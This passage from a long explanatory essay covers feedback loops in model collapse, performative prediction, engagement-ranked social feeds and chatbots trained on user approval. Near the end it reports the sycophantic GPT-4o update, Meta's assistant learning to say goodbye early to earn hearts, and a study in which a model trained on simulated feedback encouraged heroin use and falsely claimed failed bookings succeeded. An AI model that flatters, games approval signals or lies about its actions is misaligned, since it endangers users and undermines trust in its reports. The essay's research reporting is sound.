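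Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions Mill Lane, and a perfect model of those documents generates 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of the new documents mentions it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model that learns only from them may then give Mill Lane a probability of zero, and no later generation will bring it back, just as the ranker never shows the council's list again. Real models add other errors, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources: a model may be unable to represent the real pattern, or training may fail to find the best version it can represent.

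The experiment was harsh because each generation's output replaced the real text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) goes further and keeps all the earlier data, adding each new batch to it. In a simple regression model with equal batches, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large. If the data accumulates, the tenth batch is a tenth of the pool and adds 1/10² of the original error. The total after ten generations is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55 times the original, and it stays below 1.65 times however many generations follow.

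This prevents runaway failure but doesn't make generated text as good as real text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating a lot of synthetic data can still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results seem to contradict the reassuring ones partly because researchers define collapse differently. Some use it to mean that a model gets worse until it is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data. A model whose error stops rising at 1.6 times its starting level has not collapsed by the first definition but may have by the second.

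Real data can also correct a model that starts out wrong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers training sets in which a share λ comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real text. With unlimited data, each round multiplies the model's error by λ, so the error still halves in about seven rounds when 90% of the set is synthetic. Keeping all the data from earlier rounds makes correction much slower. If 10% of each new batch is real, the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold each time the error halves. The assumption of unlimited data matters because it rules out the sampling accidents that lost Mill Lane.

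Recent methods also check the generated data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates many candidate questions, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, and gets answers from a strong verified source before adding them to the training set. The verification brings in information the model lacked. But according to *SynthSentry* (2026), the known remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text or has correct labels. These assumptions may all fail for text from the open web. Language models have nevertheless kept improving since 2024 as generated text has spread online, so runaway collapse has remained a laboratory result.

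### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory of these loops. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. Economists had worried about this since the 1920s, because a trusted forecast of the economy can change how people spend. Machine learning researchers, however, usually assumed that the data came from a fixed source.

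The theory replaces a fixed source of data with D(θ), the data that result from deploying a model with settings θ. A model is stable if no other settings would have a lower average loss on the data that deploying this model produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. A model is optimal if no other would have a lower average loss when each is measured on the data that its own deployment produces. Repeated retraining is certain to converge to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data.

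A simplified version of an example from the paper shows how these differ. Suppose the true chance that a reader clicks is 0.7 + 0.2θ, where θ is how strongly the app promotes an article, and the app predicts a chance of 0.5 + θ. If θ starts at 0, the true chance is 0.70, so retraining sets θ to 0.20. This raises the true chance to 0.74, and further retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and on towards 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the prediction and the true chance are both 0.75, and the average squared error is 0.1875.

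A θ of 0.33 would lower the average squared error to 0.183. The app would predict 0.83 when the true chance is 0.77, but clicks become easier to predict as their probability moves away from a half. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways to reduce loss: learning, which means fitting the present data better, and steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that suits the model. The larger θ fits the old data worse but reduces loss by steering. The theory's "optimal" model can therefore be the more manipulative one, since it is optimal only for the loss the developer chose.

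A stable model can also be the worst available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with a formula that could describe a news app deciding how much local news to carry. Let θ be the amount, from 0 to 1, and let readers' interest settle at 0.75θ, because people lose interest in what they rarely see. The app's benefit is θ × interest − θ²/2. Full coverage gives the highest possible benefit, 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. But if the app uses a model that treats interest as fixed at 0.75, it will set θ to 0.75. Interest then drops to 0.56, so after retraining the app sets θ to 0.56, and coverage and benefit keep shrinking towards zero, the only stable point. The data at zero show no interest in local news, and can't show that more coverage would have created an audience.

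Hardt's 2026 paper gives a more hopeful result. If clicks depend 90% on the ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining can end up ranking by quality. Suppose the app starts with scores of 0.7 for the news story and 0.3 for the council's list, when their true qualities are 0.4 and 0.6. Each new score is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the quality, so the errors shrink by a tenth each time, and the list overtakes the story at the eleventh retraining. If the ranking's influence is even stronger, the developer has to penalise large scores or rescale them in each round, and retraining recovers the order of the items but not their exact quality.

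In the Pólya urn, quality has no separate influence. A's expected share of new clicks equals its present share, so it has no tendency to return to a half. Hardt's result also requires the ranking to influence different items about equally. If promotion accounts for 95% of the story's score and 90% of the list's, while quality still contributes 0.04 and 0.06, the scores settle at 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.06/0.10 = 0.6, and the worse item stays on top. Every item must also keep getting some exposure. If the ranker shows only the leader, the council's list gets no views, and retraining cannot recover its quality.

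## What happens when a feed is ranked by predicted engagement?

At best, retraining on clicks accurately estimates how likely people are to click. Whether they are glad they clicked depends instead on the score the developers chose. On most social media feeds, that score is engagement. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines engagement as any score based only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, such as likes, comments and viewing time.

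According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), people on a network like X write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred. Platforms therefore need some way to choose which posts each user sees. The companies have broad goals, such as advertising revenue, users who are happy enough to return and perhaps a healthy public debate. Narayanan points out that these goals don't help a program decide which post to show one person now, because nobody can trace her satisfaction next year to a post she saw this morning.

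Engagement is easy to measure because every post on the screen produces a response, even if the user only scrolls past. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of her responses to more than half a million videos. YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016 that they trained their models on completed views rather than thumbs-up or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more data on views.

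Engagement predictions are not very accurate for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are recommended, and even on TikTok they engage with just over 5%. But the errors matter less across millions of users, so the ranking still strongly influences which posts reach a wide audience.

### The weights decide the order

As in X's feed, the usual score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of different actions. With two actions, it is

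score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment)

Suppose the woman by the river opens a social media app, and the app has two posts to rank. One is a photo of the flooded bridge, which she has a 0.10 chance of liking and a 0.01 chance of commenting on. The other blames the council for the flood, and she has a 0.04 chance of liking it and a 0.05 chance of commenting. If likes and comments count equally, the photo ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to the complaint's 0.09. If a comment counts 15 times as much as a like, the complaint ranks first, with 0.79 to the photo's 0.25.

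The predictions are the same in both cases, but the order changes once a comment is worth more than 1.5 likes. No amount of data on her behaviour can settle whether a comment should be worth that much. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *CTRL-Rec* that platforms typically choose the weights with A/B tests, which are live experiments comparing two versions of a system. Someone still has to decide which result counts as success.

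### YouTube and Facebook change their targets

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Video makers responded with misleading or sexualised thumbnails, and the company switched to ranking by expected watch time, which counts the minutes a user watches and gives zero for a video she ignores. Suppose 10% of users click on a video with a lurid thumbnail and watch for half a minute on average, while 4% click on a guide to drying out a house and watch for six minutes. The first video ranks higher by clicks, but the guide ranks higher by expected watch time, with 0.24 minutes against 0.05.

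Watch time is still a form of engagement, and a different measure of viewing would favour different videos. TikTok gives a lot of weight to whether people finish a video, and Narayanan suspects this is why clips under 15 seconds remained so common there after the company allowed longer ones.

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a more ambitious change. The feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", with more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and the media. He expected the change to make people spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. The new score was again a weighted sum of predicted actions, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting.

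The weights became public in 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Leaving comments aside, a rumour that a dam has failed, with a 2% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reshare, would score 0.02 + 30 × 0.02 = 0.62. That is about six times the score of a photo with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reshare.

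By 2019 Facebook's staff had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 the company cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5, which would reduce the rumour's score to 0.05, half that of the photo. But it kept a high weight on comments, and divisive posts attract comments. Narayanan thinks this change may have backfired too, though he has no documents that show it. Facebook said in its defence that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That may be true, but it doesn't refute the narrower charge that the new weights gave divisive posts more reach.

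### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that the same problem can arise on a platform that only wants its users to be happy, so advertising can't be the only cause. In the paper's example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host assumes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

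Their model divides a user's decisions between two systems. System 2 is thoughtful and compares the feed with other uses of her time. System 1 is impulsive, and if a post appeals to it, she moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Let v be the average value of a post to system 2 while she is still interested, w the value of spending the same time elsewhere, q the chance after each post that she is still interested, and p the chance that a post triggers the impulse to see one more. If she uses the feed at all, then on average

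posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − w)/(1 − q) − pw/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts she wants to see. The second covers the posts she sees after she has had enough, which give her no benefit and each reduce the value of her visit by w. She stays away if a visit would have negative value overall. The table shows what happens with v = 2, w = 1 and q = 0.9 as the platform moves to content that is harder to stop viewing.

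| Chance that a post triggers "one more" (p) | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tracks only viewing sees steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. The platform can't detect the problem from session length, because better content also makes sessions longer. If p is 0 and q rises to about 0.947, the user again views 19 posts on average, but gets a net value of 19 instead of 1.

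Content that is hard to put down can be good for the user. Suppose v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. Her net value then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, at 12 posts per visit. If the platform keeps pushing for longer visits, they can reach nearly 30 posts, at which point her net value falls to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the real ones, which is a philosophical choice as much as a psychological one. They also assume that the user correctly predicts how often she will give in to impulse, which is probably too favorable to the platform. A user who underestimates her own weakness would keep coming back after the visits stopped being worthwhile, so the platform would get no warning from a sudden departure.

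### What it takes to steer a feed

Users have some control over such a feed, since they can ignore posts they would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models how much effort this takes. In the model, a user's deliberate system 2 determines whether she opens a post, and her impulsive system 1 determines how long she stays. Suppose she spends ten minutes on each tempting post she opens and four on each useful one, and she always opens the useful ones. A program that maximises viewing time will favour useful posts only if she opens fewer than 40% of the tempting ones, because at 40% both kinds average four minutes per post shown (0.4 × 10 = 4).

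A user who skips a tempting post gives up a little enjoyment now and benefits only later, through better recommendations. Shirali proves that if she plans further ahead than a critical horizon, she can steer the program towards what she values. Otherwise, she ends up with what holds her attention. The horizon can be long, partly because the program also has to distinguish her from users who really want the tempting posts.

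A low-effort signal shortens it considerably. If the app has a button that takes a small effort to press and gives no other benefit, pressing it shows real disinterest, so she no longer has to rely on refusing posts alone. The result concerns an idealised program that already knows how each kind of user behaves, so the practical lesson is the fairly modest one that a "not interested" button helps only if the ranking gives it enough weight.

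### What X's ranking selects

Evidence from real feeds supports part of this account. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API, its data service for outside programs, to request the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

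The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the unranked feed (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings typically vary) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). However, they left readers slightly happier as well as angrier, and readers were slightly more likely to say that they wanted to see such tweets (by 0.06). Readers clearly preferred the unranked feed only for political tweets (by 0.18). There is therefore good evidence that engagement ranking shows people political tweets they don't want, but little evidence that it does so with other tweets.

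In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the actions themselves. They asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. They correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

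The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well (0.30), but the ones the feed promoted from among them did not (−0.15). The table breaks this down by party and compares it with what users did themselves.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
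| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost things that fit their values, but they often reply in order to argue. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A feed ranked this way could therefore promote posts that people object to, and their further replies would then confirm the prediction that they would reply.

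This explanation fits the rest of the section neatly, which is a reason to be careful with it. The data on actions came from only 149 people, replies made up 6.8% of engagement, and Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism experimentally. In their replication, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

### Does changing the feed change people?

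A ranking that selects angry posts doesn't necessarily make people angrier in any lasting way. The largest test of this came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users on each platform to either a chronological feed or the usual ranking for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

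The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that ranking increases use, as the company intends. Guess and colleagues also found that these people saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But neither their political attitudes nor their affective polarization, the dislike people feel for supporters of the other party, measurably changed. Guess discusses two related experiments in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* One showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes.

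These are strong null results, from large samples of real users over a tense period. One objection is that the studies only took people off a ranked feed, which may not undo the effects of using it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested changes in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before.

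Among those 1,206 people, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, just as in the Meta study. This group was three times as large, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a significant effect.

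Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the explanation is whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts the ranking promoted, and people generally keep seeing posts from the accounts they follow after they leave the ranked feed. If so, the null result for switching the ranking off is weak evidence about the effect of having had it. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may react to a ranked feed differently from most users. The effect also came mainly from Republicans and independents. And since X's program may not treat all political content alike, the study can't establish that engagement ranking itself caused the effect.

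Neither change had any detectable effect on affective polarization or party loyalty, so on the outcome critics mention most, the two studies agree.

A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to alter the feed after X had ranked it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. The study covered 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, with the changes applied only in the last seven. It appeared in *Science* in 2025 under a new title.

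People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with unaltered feeds, and those who saw more flagged posts ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that run from close to zero to more than 4 degrees. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading but not in the survey afterwards.

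The changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the study was too small to rule out a loss of engagement. Even the difference in repost rates, 0.46% among people who saw fewer flagged posts and 0.74% among their controls, was not statistically significant. Flagged posts also got no more engagement than other political posts. This complicates the explanation that hostile posts rank highly because they get more engagement, although political posts as a whole did get more engagement than the rest.

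The two results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues changed how much people saw of one kind of post, while a chronological feed removes the ranking and changes many things at once, some for the worse. What people see can affect how they feel about the other party, at least for a week, but switching off engagement ranking is a poor way to control what they see.

### Asking people what they want

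If engagement is a poor guide to what people value, a feed can instead be ranked by what they say they want to see. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and simulated a feed of the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked feed. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed.

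This may be partly because there were few tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided the problem. Still, many people apparently want to see their opponents attacked even on reflection, which is some evidence against the idea that people's impulses are divisive but their reflective preferences are generous.

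Facebook tried surveys on a larger scale, asking users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and training a model to predict their answers for other posts. Posts with more reach were more likely to be "bad for the world". According to Narayanan, ranking with the first version of the model reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version.

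The episode could simply show a company putting revenue first. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that weak competition lets advertising-funded platforms neglect what users want. They concede that TikTok broke into the market, but say it did so with a better way to maximise engagement. Narayanan agrees that money matters but thinks measurement is also part of the problem. An A/B test quickly shows that people open an app less, but takes far longer to show that they have come to regret using it. Facebook, for example, found that extra notifications increased use at first but reduced it over a year. A test might never detect a harm to democracy, because the harm affects people in both groups.

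### Letting users say so directly

Many platforms already have buttons such as "see less often". Carroll, Foote and colleagues cite research which found that people rarely use these controls and that the controls often don't work. Their own system, CTRL-Rec, lets a user type a request, such as for respectful posts from a different perspective, and adds one more term to the usual formula:

new score = engagement score + weight × predicted fit with the request

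Asking a large language model to judge every item would be far too slow, so the researchers used one to judge a sample of requests and films, then trained a smaller model to imitate its judgements with embeddings. The item embeddings can be computed in advance, so a request can affect which candidates the system selects, not just the order of a list already narrowed by engagement. A request for films with bad weather returned *The Day After Tomorrow* and *The Perfect Storm*.

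In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and their engagement did not fall. Older controls failed because ordinary users didn't bother with them, and this study is weak evidence about whether they would use a new one, because its participants were film enthusiasts who had agreed to try it.

### Ranking for agreement across groups

Another alternative, called bridging, promotes posts that people on both sides of a divide value. X uses bridging for community notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Cooper and Arnao wrote that no platform had yet used bridging in a main feed.

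*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds from outside the social media companies. A browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of Americans on desktop computers from September 2024 to February 2025. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to an unaltered feed or one of the alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

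Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Part of this change came from people becoming slightly cooler towards their own party.

The effect is small, and the statistical evidence for it is not overwhelming. The researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the feeds had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The finding is more believable because all five alternatives had effects in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. The alternatives had no significant effect on well-being,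 knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

The feed of posts that both parties should value, which tested agreement across groups most directly, did not significantly reduce polarization by itself. Only two of the five feeds did, one that demoted outrage and promoted constructive posts and one that added news. The extension couldn't alter phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, and it changed the feeds of too few people to affect what others posted. Stray and colleagues expect that both limits made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform adopted such a ranking.

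The changes reduced engagement less than the companies might fear. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so at least one platform's ranking seems not to have been maximising time spent. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the decline was largest with the added news, one of the two changes that had reduced polarization.

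## Do chatbots trained on user approval repeat the pattern?

A chatbot writes replies instead of ranking other people's posts, but its developers also have to choose what to score. Paid raters can compare two replies to the same prompt. Live users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a heart, or pick the better of two. The company can also record how long people talk and whether they come back the next day. How much a chatbot resembles a feed depends largely on which of these signals the company uses for training and which it only monitors.

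### What companies train on and what they watch

Companies publish little about this, and the best evidence covers OpenAI, Meta and a smaller company, Chai Research. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of a failed update in April 2025. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe a shift within OpenAI from professionals' evaluations towards feedback from users. People involved in the training told them that much of this feedback came from asking users which of two replies they preferred, which ChatGPT did millions of times a day.

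Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They found that daily and weekly return rates had also become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. They did not report that OpenAI trained on return rates directly.

Meta trained experimental versions of Meta AI, its general assistant, on users' heart reactions (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). For its role-playing characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, paid raters supplied the main reward (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). Chai's researchers had earlier used conversation length as a training signal (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023).

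| System | Signals used to train the chatbot or choose its replies | Signals used to compare versions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Professionals' evaluations, users' thumbs and choices between replies | Users' preferences, return rates |
| Meta AI, experimental versions | Raters' comparisons, users' hearts | Users' hearts |
| Meta's characters | Raters' comparisons; users' thumbs and continued chats only help select training examples | How often and how much people use the characters |
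| Chai, 2023 | Whether users kept talking, whether they asked for a different reply | Conversation length, return after 30 days |

The last column matters because if a company tests five versions and releases the one with the best return rate, return rates shape the product even though no reward model predicts them. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, an outer loop that kept the most successful copies was enough to produce behaviour that the immediate reward did not favour.

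Using paid raters doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. Nie and colleagues asked theirs which of two replies was more engaging, so the raters were estimating engagement.

### Training for longer conversations

Chai's system worked much like a small feed ranker. People used the app to talk to chatbots that played friends, mentors or fictional characters. For each message, a language model fine-tuned on novels generated four replies, a smaller model scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring one.

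Irvine and colleagues trained the scoring model on what users had done after past replies. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would keep the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third required both. The researchers tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a chatbot that had no scoring model.

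| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether people would keep talking lengthened conversations most, but predicting whether they would accept the reply raised retention twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. In other tests, the best scoring models lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

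*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar tension in the records of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. People who had very long sessions with Zo had fewer sessions overall. This is only a correlation, but both results suggest that time spent is a poor proxy even if a company's only goal is to keep its users. Neither study measured whether the conversations benefited users.

### Training on hearts

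Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and related to whether people came back. They chose the heart, which users leave by pressing and holding a reply. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For someone with a 50% chance of returning, that is a rise to about 52%. People who already like the assistant may leave more hearts, so we can't conclude from this figure that earning hearts makes anyone return.

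Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The developers learn very little from the other 999, because a user who leaves no heart may have disliked the reply or may never react to anything. The researchers nevertheless trained a reward model to separate replies with hearts from replies without them. They trained three versions of the assistant with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

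| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues found that the version of their assistant with the largest gain in hearts, 28%, lost 16% on helpfulness, and that both versions trained on hearts lost some safety. Yet they write in their introduction that the assistant stayed helpful and safe while hearts rose by up to that amount. The assistant also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so this part of the reward gave little protection against pleasant but false replies.

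People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye early. In one exchange, it said goodbye at nearly every turn while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Chai's scoring model favoured replies that kept people talking, whereas training on hearts favoured replies that ended the conversation. "User approval" therefore covers different targets, and the side effects depend on when and why people give the signal.

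Search researchers would recognise the mistake, because a reply's place in the conversation affects hearts much as a result's rank affects clicks. A developer could try comparing replies only with others from the same point in a conversation. Han and colleagues instead suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. They credit recommendation research with showing that clicks and likes can replace hand-made labels at scale, but the three papers they cite for this describe large working systems, not the research on correcting biased feedback.

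Nie and colleagues found the same bias towards endings, and several other biases, on Meta's characters. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often did to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. Reaction rates also varied greatly between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type. Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards and used them only to help select training examples.

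Their reward from paid raters failed in a different way. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The best raised how regularly people used the characters by 8.8% and how much they used them by 19.4%. The exception was version 12. Use per active person fell by 2.9%, even though a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. The team has since treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

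Checking the reward model against engagement is a sensible safeguard against a model that predicts engagement badly, but it can't detect a change that increases engagement at the user's expense.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

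Suppose the woman by the river tells ChatGPT that she plans to repaint her flooded rooms next week. A frank reply that the walls need much longer to dry scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up. A reply that praises her energy scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the thumbs-up score is added with a weight of 0.2, the frank reply scores higher, 0.86 to 0.74. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.3 to 1.1. The order changes at a weight of 0.5, as the order of two posts in a feed can change when comments are given more weight.

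The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people also came back daily more often with this version than with its rivals. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks did not test for it. The company released the update because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

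Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

The episode is the closest known parallel to a feed that optimises engagement, but it is weaker evidence against training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than many retellings suggest. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial individually. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the new reward. The version OpenAI restored predated that reward but was also sycophantic, as the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. Part of the problem must therefore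 have had another cause, possibly users' choices between pairs of replies, which had already shaped GPT-4o.

The case against relying on A/B tests is stronger. The test worked as intended and showed that users preferred the flattering version, so more participants would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Flattery is a fairly mild result of training on approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied how much worse the results could be. Carroll had earlier simulated recommenders that shift their users' preferences, and the new experiments applied a similar idea to chatbots.

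The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. It talked to simulated users, and another language model decided how satisfied each user would be. The best- and worst-rated conversations became examples of what to do and what to avoid, and after each round of training the researchers collected new conversations from the updated model. They tried four settings:

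- users who wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs
- users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time
- users who wanted a booking when the booking tool was broken
- users who asked about politics and revealed their own views

In the first version, every simulated user could be won over by bad behaviour, and the model learned to behave this way within a few rounds. It encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit, and it told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

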